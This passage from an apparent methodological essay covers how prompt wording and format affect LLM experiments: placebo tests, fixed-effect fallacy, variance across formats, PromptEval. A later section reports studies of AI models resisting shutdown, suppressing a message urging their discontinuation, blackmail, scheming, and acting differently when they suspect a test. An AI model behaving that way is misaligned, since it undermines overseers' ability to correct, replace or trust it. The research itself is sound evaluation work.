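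They had more success telling the model about the experiment. In the new prompt, they explained that the price was drawn at random from a certain range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 53 points to 40, which is still very large. They also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, which may explain some of the improvement.

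Disclosing random assignment in the prompt is less suitable when the experiment studies the model itself. A prompt stating that the patient's gender was assigned at random would reveal a test for bias, and the model might then answer differently than it would with a real patient.

Lin, Yun and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the placebo test to simulated users in *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026). Two copies of the same user, described only by age and sex, talked to an AI assistant that was biased either for or against a certain book or film. The researchers then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics. A chat about a film can't change a person's race, but in most models the answers differed between the two arms. The answers also differed in another experiment, where the treatment was a leading statement before a political survey question. Race and citizenship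 are the more convincing checks, because a leading statement might also change what real people say about their politics.

Only some of the details added to the simulated users' descriptions helped. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first widened the gap between the arms in several models. Adding answers to questions chosen for their relevance to the treatment and outcome then narrowed it. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds of added detail and then settled, which suggests that differences between the simulated users had distorted the early estimates.

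### Gaps in the instructions

Prompts leave out instructions as well as facts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible. For example, a travel assistant's prompt may not specify whether to remind people about visas. The researchers collected 60 requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and measured how often the replies met each requirement.

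In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but their success depended on the rest of the prompt. In an analysis that controlled for conflicts between requirements, success varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. However, stating many requirements in one prompt also reduced success. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the figures fell to 85.0% and 79.7%, respectively.

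*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that named the task and the possible answers, on classification tests like those in the early sensitivity studies. On MMLU, the fuller instructions raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. Results elsewhere were mixed. When the smaller Llama-3.2-3B classified film reviews, the fuller instructions lowered average accuracy from 82.6% to 77.6% and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 points to 11.9. Both models were base versions, not trained to follow instructions. Adding solved examples and using versions trained to follow instructions reduced the spread more reliably.

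Part of this gain comes from scoring. After a minimal prompt, the model often assigned each label a probability below one in a thousand, so vague prompts are one cause of the log-likelihood scoring failures that Hua and colleagues describe.

More information about the choice can also weaken the effect of wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between a safe option and a gamble. One version described the safe option as saving 200 of 600 people, and another described it as resulting in 400 deaths. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording stressed losses. When they could first read two cards with details about the options, the gap shrank in all six models. It rarely became negligible, though, and with four cards GPT-4o-mini's gap rose again to 66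 points, above its original 60. The cards also mostly counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models toward the safe option without making them less sensitive to the wording.

### Why averaging over paraphrases doesn't solve the problem

In the same experiment, the gap without cards differed by 7 to 50 points between the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model. This is effect sensitivity, because the wording changed the size of a treatment effect. Averaging over many paraphrases would give a steadier estimate, but it would remove only the differences between paraphrases. Every paraphrase of the gain version still stressed what would be saved, so if that emphasis suggests something about the situation, averaging would not remove its influence.

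In the invented grocery example, ten ways of writing "$10" would all suggest the upscale store, so the average effect would stay at 2 points instead of 20. Adding paraphrases would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found unwanted associations that survived rewording. They described a simulated user as liking or disliking risk, then asked whether the user would choose a vivid or a muted phone case. Users who liked risk tended to get the vivid case. Across 477 scenarios that paired traits in this way, the shift almost stopped when the prompt stated a definite preference on the second trait, such as for muted colors, but not when it said the user had no preference. With that statement in the prompt, the supposedly irrelevant trait still moved the choice by more than 15 percentage points in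 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. Paraphrasing the statement didn't reliably help. Across scenarios, the shifts left a net bias toward one side, about as large as when the prompt didn't mention the second trait.

These associations can distort the effect researchers want to measure. Ren and colleagues asked simulated users to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one. They stated that the brochure colors were random and that the user had no color preference. Liking risk raised the share choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other muted, but by only 69.5 points when the colors were swapped. The gap came from three of the five models. Using each color scheme half the time balances the two, but in four models the average effect was still less than 90% of the effect without any colors.

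This experiment also counts against the idea that models respond reasonably to information. The prompt had ruled out any connection between color and risk, and two of the models with large gaps correctly reported the user's neutrality at least 97% of the time, but their choices still shifted. A model's answers to placebo questions can therefore look fine while its decisions depend on details that should not matter.

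### A full description answers a narrower question

If a researcher states the patient's job, income, insurance and distance from the clinic, the model can infer less about the rest of her life from her gender, but the result applies only to a patient in exactly those circumstances. Dafoe and colleagues call such effects local. Their story about a president who is shot isolates the effect of democracy in countries where one death could end it. Respondents thought the story was far more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe.

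Extra detail can also make a scenario implausible, as with a Western European democracy that tries criminals under Sharia law. It can even strengthen an unwanted inference. For example, respondents may infer more about a country's religion from the fact that it is a democracy if the scenario is set in the Middle East than if it is set elsewhere.

Whether an inference is unwanted depends on the research question. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, respondents judged a welfare applicant named Emily or Latoya. When respondents were told how good a worker the applicant was, their assumptions about work history and criminal record differed less between the two names, but their assumptions about childhood did not. A researcher who wants to isolate racial hostility has to remove all such assumptions. But if an auditor wants to know whether a model treats Latoya worse, a model that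 infers a poor work record from her name is discriminating, and a prompt that supplies a good record would hide this.

### Changes that carry no information

This view doesn't explain why replacing a colon with a line break would change an answer, since formatting changes like this leave the content the same and tell the model nothing new. Lin's review for psychologists classes the effects of spacing, punctuation and option labels as failures of parallel-forms reliability, meaning that two versions of a test that should give the same result don't.

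Most other changes fall somewhere between a new fact and a new separator:

| Change to the prompt | What a careful reader could infer |
|---|---|
| A different price, gender or name | Other facts that tend to go with it |
| Hedged or emotional language | How worried or certain the writer is |
| Typing errors | Perhaps haste, or limited command of the language |
| Different solved examples | What the task is and how common each answer is |
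| The same examples or options in another order | Very little |
| Different spacing, separators or option labels | Nothing relevant to the answer |

The view is strongest for the first rows and fails for the last. Even in the first rows, a model can draw the wrong conclusion from real information. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in fields such as law and medicine, worded to suggest what the user already believed. The models often changed their answers, even though the wording is evidence about the user and not about the law.

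Vague prompts at most amplify the effect of a separator. When a prompt doesn't make the task clear, the model may give several answers nearly equal probability, so that a trivial change tips the result. This might help explain why spacing matters so much in some studies. Pecher and colleagues point out that several well-known studies of sensitivity, including those by Zhao and colleagues and by Sclar and colleagues, used prompts without proper instructions. But Sclar and colleagues' prompts did contain solved examples, which Pecher and colleagues found to be the most dependable remedy, and large spreads remained.

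*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared rewording a prompt for simulated study participants with changing the information it supplied. Across the original prompt and two paraphrases that kept the information the same, the evaluation score varied by up to 13.3 percentage points. The score varied more across four designs that supplied different information, in all four combinations of model and study tested. Phrasing alone still had an effect, though, which this view can't easily explain.

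## The view that prompts are a sample and need sampling statistics

If rewording a prompt changes a model's answers even when it adds no information, a researcher can treat the choice of wording as partly luck. The researcher could have written many other prompts, just as a pollster could have called a different 1,000 voters. On this view, the error bar on a treatment effect has to account for the choice of prompt as well as the choice of items. Psychologists had the same argument about the words used in their experiments long before language models existed.

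### The fixed-effect fallacy

In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni imagine a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would rather report that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs, but six words can't support that claim unless the analysis allows for other nouns and verbs behaving differently. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman complained in the 1960s that many studies of language would have "little scientific point" if their conclusions held only for the words used.

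Herbert Clark named the mistake in a 1973 paper, "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy". Statisticians call a factor fixed if the study includes every case of interest, and random if the cases stand in for a larger population. Clark's complaint was that researchers treated their participants as random and their words as fixed, and then drew conclusions about language in general. The remedy combines two test statistics. F1 tests whether an effect would hold for new participants, and F2 tests whether it would hold for new words:

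min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

Min F′ is always smaller than both F1 and F2, so strong evidence about people can't make up for weak evidence about words. If F1 is 20 and F2 is 3, min F′ is only 2.6.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often each test finds an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone did so at least ten times as often as intended. But min F′ did so less often than intended when the words differed little from one another, or when the treatment affected all participants alike.

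Yarkoni (2022) extended the argument in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely model differences between participants, but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalize over them. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly inflate false positives and leads to sweeping claims with little connection to the statistics behind them. An experiment with 1,000 vignettes in one format has the same weakness, because its error bar reflects variation between vignettes but not between formats.

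Prompt researchers have one advantage over Clark's contemporaries because they can use the same format in both arms. The choice of format then adds uncertainty only through effect sensitivity. A study comparing nouns with verbs has to use different words in each arm, so an odd choice of nouns can create a difference by itself.

### The variance of an average effect

The statistical model starts from the idea that each format has its own treatment effect, made up of an average and a deviation:

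effect in format f = τ + d(f)

Here τ (tau) is the average effect over all the formats of interest, and d(f) is how far format f departs from it. The deviations average zero and have a standard deviation of σ_F. For a single item i, the difference between the treated and untreated answers is:

difference for item i in format f = τ + d(f) + a(i) + e(i, f)

The term a(i) is the item's own deviation, which is the same in every format. For example, some patients' cases are close calls and react more to any treatment. The last term, e(i, f), is whatever is specific to that item in that format, including random variation between samples.

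Now suppose the researcher runs the same n items in k formats and averages all the differences. Averaging m independent deviations divides their variance by m. There are k format deviations, n item deviations and k × n leftover terms, so:

variance of the estimate = σ_F²/k + σ_I²/n + σ_E²/(k × n)

where σ_I and σ_E are the standard deviations of the item and leftover terms. The item term doesn't shrink as k grows, because the same items appear in every format. The format term doesn't shrink as n grows.

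As an invented example, suppose effects vary across formats with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and item noise has a standard deviation of 40 points per item, with 1,000 items. (A flip rate of 16% with no average effect would produce that much item noise.) For simplicity, the item noise is the same in every format, so σ_E is zero. The usual error bar includes only item noise, so it is 40/√1,000, or about 1.3 points. With one format, the true standard error is √(8² + 40²/1,000), or about 8.1 points. With 16 formats, it is √(8²/16 + 40²/1,000), or about 2.4 points.

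Because the usual error bar is too small, a researcher who uses one format will find a "significant" effect about 76% of the time when the average effect across formats is zero, instead of the intended 5%. The effect is real in that format, but it doesn't hold in general. Running 16 formats doesn't help if the analysis treats the 16,000 differences as independent. The calculated error bar falls to 0.3 points, and the false-positive rate rises to about 79%.

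The next table spends the same budget of 16,000 pairs of prompts in different ways.

| Formats | Items in each format | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4.0 points |
| 16 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 25 | 640 | 2.2 points |
| 160 | 100 | 4.0 points |

Adding items can't make up for having too few formats. With four formats, even an unlimited supply of vignettes leaves a standard error of 4 points. Even if the researcher already knew how much effects vary across formats, a true average effect of 10 points would then reach significance only about 70% of the time. Conversely, the last row shows that 100 items are too few no matter how many formats there are.

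Researchers can use fewer model calls by giving each item its own randomly chosen format and using that format for both the treated and untreated versions. With 1,000 items and as many formats, the standard error is √((8² + 40²)/1,000), or about 1.3 points, and the design needs no more model calls than the single-format experiment. But the researcher learns little about any one format, so an average near zero could hide positive effects in some formats and negative ones in others.

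### How large the format term is

These results depend on σ_F, the standard deviation of the effect across formats, and the 8 points assumed for it is an invented value. If σ_F were only 1 point, a single format would give a standard error of 1.6, and the usual 1.3 would be nearly right. Most of the variation that has been measured is in scores rather than effects, but rewording changed the effect in Chandramouli and Gernand's framing experiment by at least 7 points in every model.

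A researcher can estimate σ_F from the spread of effects across two or more formats, after subtracting the part due to noise within each format. The estimate is imprecise when there are few formats. If deviations follow a normal distribution and four formats show a standard deviation of 8 points, the true figure could plausibly be from 4.5 to 30. With 16 formats and the same standard deviation, the range narrows to about 6 to 12.

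The leftover term also matters. Sadrieh found that the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in scores on individual examples, and for more than 70% on two of the tests. Those figures are for scores rather than treatment effects, but if effects behave similarly, running more formats also averages away some of the item noise. In the invented example, making half of the item variance specific to the format would lower the standard error from 2.4 points to 2.2 with 16 formats and leave it at 8.1 with one.

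Splitting variance between items, formats and their interaction is the basic method of generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to measure how much test scores depend on the particular questions, graders or occasions. Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score is a simpler split of the same kind.

### Model rankings across paraphrases

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early test of single-prompt evaluation and focused on model rankings. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks, LMentry (simple word puzzles) and BIG-bench Hard (harder reasoning problems). People removed faulty paraphrases, leaving about 240 per task for LMentry and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. The researchers then ran up to 16 open models on 100 items with every paraphrase.

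They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the reasoning tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. This is a worst case, because the researchers picked the pair of paraphrases whose rankings agreed least.

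Some of this disagreement comes from sources other than phrasing. With 100 items, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 5 points, enough to reorder models of similar ability. On BIG-bench Hard, the scorer accepted only exact matches with the answer key, and Hua and colleagues blame this kind of rule for much of the apparent sensitivity. On LMentry, models built on LLaMA scored below 5% on many paraphrases, which may be as much because their answers took an unexpected form as because they were wrong. So the low values of W show that a ranking from one prompt is unreliable under the usual scoring, but they overstate how much the models' abilities depend on phrasing.

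### Average, best and worst prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of many prompts depends on who will use it. A company that builds one application can search for the prompt that works best and use only that one, so it should compare models by their best scores. A developer presenting a new model should report the average. For a platform that serves many tasks, where users see and write prompts, they propose a combined score:

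combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

The choice of metric makes a large difference. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with a best score of 0.74, but it averaged 0.17. Its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32.

The best score is also the one most easily inflated by chance. If 240 prompts all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors on 100 items were independent, the highest score would be about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new items. Chance likewise makes the worst score too low. Quantiles are less affected, such as the 5% quantile, which is the score that 95% of the prompts reach or exceed.

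The same summaries support different claims about a treatment. The average effect over formats is the natural estimate of what the treatment usually does. The largest effect supports only the claim that the treatment has an effect in some format. To claim that the effect holds however the prompt is written, a researcher needs the smallest effect, or a low quantile, and has to check that it still has the same sign. In the table of three invented formats at the start, the effects were 20, 20 and 0 points. Their average is 13 points, but the effect doesn't hold in every format because it is zero in one of them.

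### Estimating the whole distribution cheaply

Running 100 formats on a full test costs 100 times as much as running one. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, avoids most of that cost by running each template on a few items and predicting the rest. It borrows its model from educational testing, where examiners compare students who answered different questions. In its simplest form:

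probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ(f) − β(i))])

Here θ(f) measures how well the model does with template f, and β(i) measures how hard item i is. If θ is 0.5 and β is −0.5, the probability is 73%.

PromptEval first picks random pairs of templates and items, balanced so that each template gets about the same number of items and each item about the same number of templates. It then fits θ and β to the graded answers. For each template, it averages the observed results with the predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the items that weren't run with that template. Sorting the 100 scores gives an estimate of the whole distribution of scores across templates. Better versions also use features of the template, such as whether it contains colons or line breaks, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

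On MMLU, an exam-style test, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate performance quantiles across 100 templates with as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers per subject, two for each template. The extreme quantiles, which matter for worst-case performance, needed more. They interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5% quantile as what a user without that skill might get.

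They also ran 15 open models on all 100 templates. The models' average scores over the 57 subjects changed little from template to template, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 points. Averaging over subjects evidently cancels much of the sensitivity, and a study confined to one topic can't rely on that. The choice of prompt also mattered for an LLM judge. When GPT-4o-mini compared four models of similar ability under 100 judging prompts, the models' order changed in 36% of them.

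The simple formula leaves out the interaction between template and item, which Sadrieh found to be large. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of templates and items increase, but the proof assumes that the formula is correct. Their tests on real data are more reassuring because they compared the estimates with complete results, but they concerned accuracy, not treatment effects. To study a treatment, a researcher would have to estimate the treated and untreated rates for each template and take the difference within each template. Subtracting the median untreated rate from the median treated rate wouldn't work, because the two medians may come from different templates.

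Later work has mostly widened the range of prompts. Sadrieh describes DOVE, a 2025 dataset by Habba and colleagues that varies separators, option labels, instruction wording and few-shot examples together. That breadth matters because researchers can learn little about other kinds of change by sampling only one. A researcher who samples 16 paraphrases with the same layout may underestimate σ_F, since layout mattered more than paraphrasing in Kamal and colleagues' tests.

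### Nobody has defined the population of prompts

The usual formula for a standard error assumes random draws from a population. A pollster can list the voters in a country and give each the same chance of selection, but nobody has a list of all the ways to write a prompt. Even with one, a researcher would have to decide how much weight to give each prompt. Two prompts that differ by a comma could count as one member of the population or two. If the population is undefined, so are τ and σ_F, the mean and standard deviation of effects over it, and the 2.4 points of uncertainty in the worked example would apply to an undefined quantity.

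The way researchers generate prompts determines the population of prompts they sample from. Mizrahi and colleagues had a model rewrite the benchmarks' own instructions, which probably keeps the paraphrases close to the originals. Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of their judging prompts and kept 100 after deleting those that were too similar, which makes the sample more varied. The two procedures could give quite different values of σ_F for the same model and task. Model-written paraphrases may also be unusually easy for models to follow, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may prefer text written by models.

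In the worked example, suppose half of the format variance (32 of the 64 squared points) comes from who wrote the prompt and half from differences between prompts by the same writer. A researcher who collects 16 paraphrases written by one model observes only the second half, and calculates a standard error of √(32/16 + 1.6), or 1.9 points. The true standard error is √(32 + 32/16 + 1.6), or 6.0 points. This is the fixed-effect fallacy again, with writers rather than words treated as fixed. Four prompts from each of four writers would reduce the true standard error to 3.4 points.

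There is some evidence that who writes a prompt affects how well a model performs. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on LMentry, the benchmark's original instructions beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest model, they scored 21 points higher on average. The originals were evidently not typical of the paraphrases. They may have been clearer, or the models may have seen them in training.

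Mizrahi and colleagues checked whether the instability was peculiar to GPT-3.5-Turbo's writing. On 14 other tasks, they used 7 to 12 instructions that people had written after the models were trained, and Kendall's W again varied widely, from 0.32 to 0.91. Models are therefore sensitive to human paraphrases too, although the tasks were different, so the results don't establish that people and GPT-3.5-Turbo produce the same amount of variation. They also found that removing the faulty paraphrases barely changed the rankings. Errors in the pool therefore do little harm, but the pool may still be unrepresentative.

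The objection is a poor defense of using one prompt, because a single prompt is also a sample from an undefined population. Reporting only the item noise amounts to assuming that σ_F is zero.

### Sampling real prompts

One reply is to define the population of prompts by actual use. If a company wants to know how a chatbot treats men and women who ask for medical advice, the relevant prompts are the ones people send it, weighted by how often they occur. The average effect then has a clear meaning, and typing errors and odd layouts are as common in the population as they are in practice.

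Sampling prompts from a service's logs works best for predicting what will happen in that service. It is less useful for isolating a cause, because people who write differently also ask about different things. A patient who writes "28F" may be used to medical forums and may describe symptoms differently from one who writes "I'm a woman in my twenties". To separate wording from content, a person or model has to rewrite the same case in many users' styles. The results are also specific to one product and period, since people change how they write as they get used to a model. Outside researchers rarely have access to the logs.

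Some experiments have no such users. In a test of whether a model resists shutdown, the researcher invents the scenario. Developers' instructions to deployed agents might serve as a population from which to sample its format, but most are private. Weighting prompts by frequency can also give little weight to the cases that matter most. A format that makes up 0.1% of traffic hardly affects the average, but in a service with a hundred million users it could still reach many people.

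### Declaring a finite set

The other reply is to list the formats in advance and make claims only about them. PromptEval does this, since it estimates scores for a given pool of templates, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool. FormatSpread's grammar does something similar. If the list has K formats and the researcher runs k of them, chosen at random, the format term becomes:

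(σ_F²/k) × (1 − k/K)

With 16 formats from a list of 100, the standard error in the worked example falls from 2.4 points to 2.2. If the researcher runs all 100, the format term disappears and the standard error returns to 1.3 points. This time the small standard error is correct, because the claim covers only those 100 formats.

That solves the statistical problem by giving up the general claim, and Coleman's complaint then applies. Few readers care about 100 particular templates, and most will generalize from them whatever the researcher writes. How far they can reasonably generalize depends on how the researcher made the list. If one model paraphrased one instruction 100 times, an effect that appears in every version may still depend on something the versions share. A list that covers several writers, layouts, option orders and ways of answering is a harder test, and an effect that keeps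 its sign throughout is more likely to hold in formats outside the list. That judgment depends on the variety of the formats, which the standard error doesn't measure.

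## The view that effects can hold where rates do not

The more treatment effects vary between prompt formats, the more a single format can mislead a researcher, but few experiments have measured this variation. Some researchers expect effects to vary much less than rates do, so they focus on comparing conditions rather than on the rates themselves.

Simulated elections show why this view is appealing. In *FlockVote* (2025), where language models played the voters in a US presidential election, trivial edits to the prompt moved support for the Democrats from 36.2% to 58.6%. A forecast from any one of those prompts would be unreliable. But a researcher could still test whether bad economic news lowers Democratic support by running the simulation with and without the news under the same prompt. If changing the prompt shifts support equally in both runs, the estimated effect of the news stays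 the same.

Järviniemi and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in *Propensity Inference* (April 2026). They preregistered their questions and analysis.

### Why compare conditions

They studied what they call unsanctioned behavior, in which a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. A high rate of this behavior is weak evidence about its cause. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario built to provoke resistance, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself. Or the researchers may have found an input that exploits a weakness, and could have found another for almost any behavior. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by removing the threat to the model and checking whether it resists less.

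Low rates are just as ambiguous. If a newly trained model rarely interferes with shutdown, the training may have weakened self-preservation, or it may have made the model reluctant to disturb anything people have set up. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by comparing cases where interfering would change the outcome with cases where it wouldn't.

A post by a member of the team, *methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's blackmail experiments. According to the post, the experiments are strong evidence that current safety training can fail, but not evidence of why it failed, because role-playing would explain the blackmail as well as strategic reasoning would.

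### Twelve factors varied independently

The researchers built 11 environments in which a model does office work and can misbehave. In one, it picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it can fail to send an email its user asked for. An LLM judge checked each transcript for the specific action. The researchers then wrote 12 factors into the environments, except for a few that didn't fit.

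| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the instructions | An instruction to avoid unwanted actions |
| A conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals | An instruction to act independently or consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | An instruction on how to reason |
| Human review of the AI's actions | The amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether the action would achieve anything | The date of the scenario |
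| Whether people can read the AI's reasoning | The name of the tag around the reasoning |

The strategic factors change what an AI pursuing a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving, while the other factors don't, or at least not in any way that theories of goal-driven AI predict.

For every run, the software chose each factor's value at random, independently of the others. Runs with a goal conflict therefore had, on average, the same mix of dates, tags and instructions as runs without one, so those features can't explain a difference between them. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

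### Why odds ratios

They analyzed the samples with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a sum:

log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors, each c is the amount that a value adds to the log-odds, and the intercept b sets the baseline. When the researchers pooled their data, they gave each combination of model and environment its own b but used the same c values for all of them. The formula therefore expresses the view that levels can differ freely while effects stay the same.

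Raising e to the power of a difference in c gives an odds ratio. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, even though the first makes the behavior five times as common. The odds ratios for these two rises are 5.2 and 1.2.

Conversely, the same odds ratio can correspond to very different changes in percentage points. The next table applies an odds ratio of 3 to several starting rates.

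| Rate without treatment | Rate with treatment | Change in points | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 42.9% | 22.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 1.07 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 1.01 |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates only when the behavior is rare. UK AISI's own summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, equates an odds ratio of 1.5 with a rate about 1.5 times as high. But at that odds ratio, a rate that starts at 50% rises only to 60%.

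### Goals, tags and filler

Stating a goal and creating a goal conflict had the largest effects among the strategic factors, with odds ratios of roughly 1.5. Instructions to avoid unwanted actions also had large effects, as did instructions to act independently or consult people.

The researchers fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. Where a goal instruction or goal conflict had a significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behavior, as they had expected, in 92% of cases. If the effects were accidents of particular scenarios, increases and decreases should have been about equally common. The 92% figure excludes combinations without a significant effect, so it doesn't show that goals matter almost everywhere. Threats and claims about the privacy of reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of human review and the action's chance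 of success were less consistent still. Rates of unsanctioned behavior varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved in 92% of runs in one environment and 8% in another.

Features closer to prompt format mostly had little effect. The researchers told models to write their reasoning inside a tag and tried eight names for it, such as "thinking" and "cot". The name had very small effects, few of which clearly differed from zero. One that did came from "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" in the most capable quarter of the models. Alignment tests often use that tag, and some researchers suspect models have learned to behave differently when they see it. Rephrasing the user's instructions also had practically no effect.

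The effect of irrelevant content depended on the developer. With more of it, such as 16 emails to sort instead of eight, Anthropic's models misbehaved more and Meta's misbehaved less, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results. A researcher who tested only one company's models could easily have reported their response to distraction as true of language models in general.

These results support the view less directly than they seem to. Tags and rephrasings barely changed the rates, so the experiment didn't test whether the effects of goals hold when format shifts the rates a lot. The 12 factors also didn't include spacing, separators or option order, which caused many of the largest changes in test scores.

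### How much of the behavior is strategic

The study's main question was how much of the behavior the strategic factors explain. The researchers fitted four regressions and measured how well each predicted the data by its log-likelihood. A used the strategic factors, B the non-strategic ones, C all 12, and D only the intercepts. The strategic share is:

strategic share = ½ × [(A − D) + (C − B)] / (C − D)

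The strategic factors' share is based on the average improvement in fit from adding them to a statistical model with no factors and to one that already has the non-strategic factors. If the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, the strategic factors add 60 units in the first case and 50 in the second, so their share is 55%. For most of the 17 language models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly over half. UK AISI calls the split "somewhat arbitrary" because a different choice of factors could have changed it.

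The size of the goal effects also depended on which environments were included. In four of the 11, unsanctioned behavior could have been well-intentioned or a mistake. Leaving those four out greatly reduced the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts in the more capable half of the models. Much of the original effect came from the environment with the unsent email, where the Claude 4.5 models almost never disobeyed unless there was a goal conflict. When there was, they often asked the user to clarify the request, which may be sensible. The direction of the effects was about as consistent without the four environments as with them.

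Random assignment doesn't separate a factor from the text that expresses it. The researchers described goal conflicts in several multi-paragraph messages but often conveyed more subtly whether an action would succeed, so some of the difference between those effects may come from how prominent each factor was. Goal conflict also raised the odds that a Claude 4.5 model would voice a suspicion of being tested, by up to a factor of two, which is a failure of information equivalence.

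### Circular analysis

The researchers had to modify their scenarios until some unsanctioned behavior appeared, so they risked circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to select what to test and then to test it. In its example, a manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons, but when the experimenters divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, the quiet ones appear to have become more active. Some were quiet only by chance, so their next measurements move back toward the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

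The error can be large in the earlier example, where a researcher tunes a scenario and then deletes the threat. Suppose that one wording in 20 makes a model misbehave in 30% of runs, that all other wordings produce no misbehavior, and that content makes no difference. The tuned scenario has one of the wordings that produce misbehavior. Deleting the threat creates a new wording, which has only a 1-in-20 chance of being another. The expected rate falls from 30% to 1.5%, and the threat appears to have caused nearly all of the misbehavior.

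Collecting more data on the two prompts doesn't help. New measurements would expose the mistake in the neuron example, but here the original wording does produce misbehavior in 30% of runs, and 10,000 more runs would only confirm that. The researcher has to test the threat in scenarios that weren't selected for producing misbehavior when the threat was present, or compare removing the threat with removing something irrelevant.

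Järviniemi and colleagues tried each modification on randomly drawn settings of the factors, so that they tuned the environments to raise misbehavior on average rather than in one favored condition. They also chose the models for these trials at random to avoid tuning the environments to any single model.

The draws protected only partly against bias because they weren't uniform. Goal conflict and some kind of threat were each present in 75% of runs. The researchers therefore had more feedback from those conditions when tuning the environments, which could make misbehavior look rarer without them. They acknowledge this bias but don't think it is a major limitation. They are less sure that the results apply outside environments they had optimized to produce misbehavior, in some cases with around a dozen modifications.

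Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) selected the scenarios for *SchemeArena* in a way that is more open to this problem. They kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed when its instructions included a long-term goal and a hint about how to pursue it. They then removed the hint or the goal and measured how much less the models schemed. Since every scenario had already produced scheming with both present, some decrease was likely regardless of how much the goal contributed. The selection probably makes the effect of goals look larger than it would in unselected scenarios, though it doesn't show that goals have no effect.

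### A stable direction and an unstable size

Specification-curve analysis tests more directly whether an effect holds when the prompt changes. A researcher lists the defensible ways to run a study, estimates the effect under each one, sorts the estimates and examines the whole distribution. Social scientists developed the method for choices in data analysis, such as which variables to control for. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied it to prompts for simulated voters.

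The study varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the system instructions, the temperature and the number of few-shot examples, which gave 2,592 possible combinations across six models. It ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and measured the gap between simulated supporters of the two parties.

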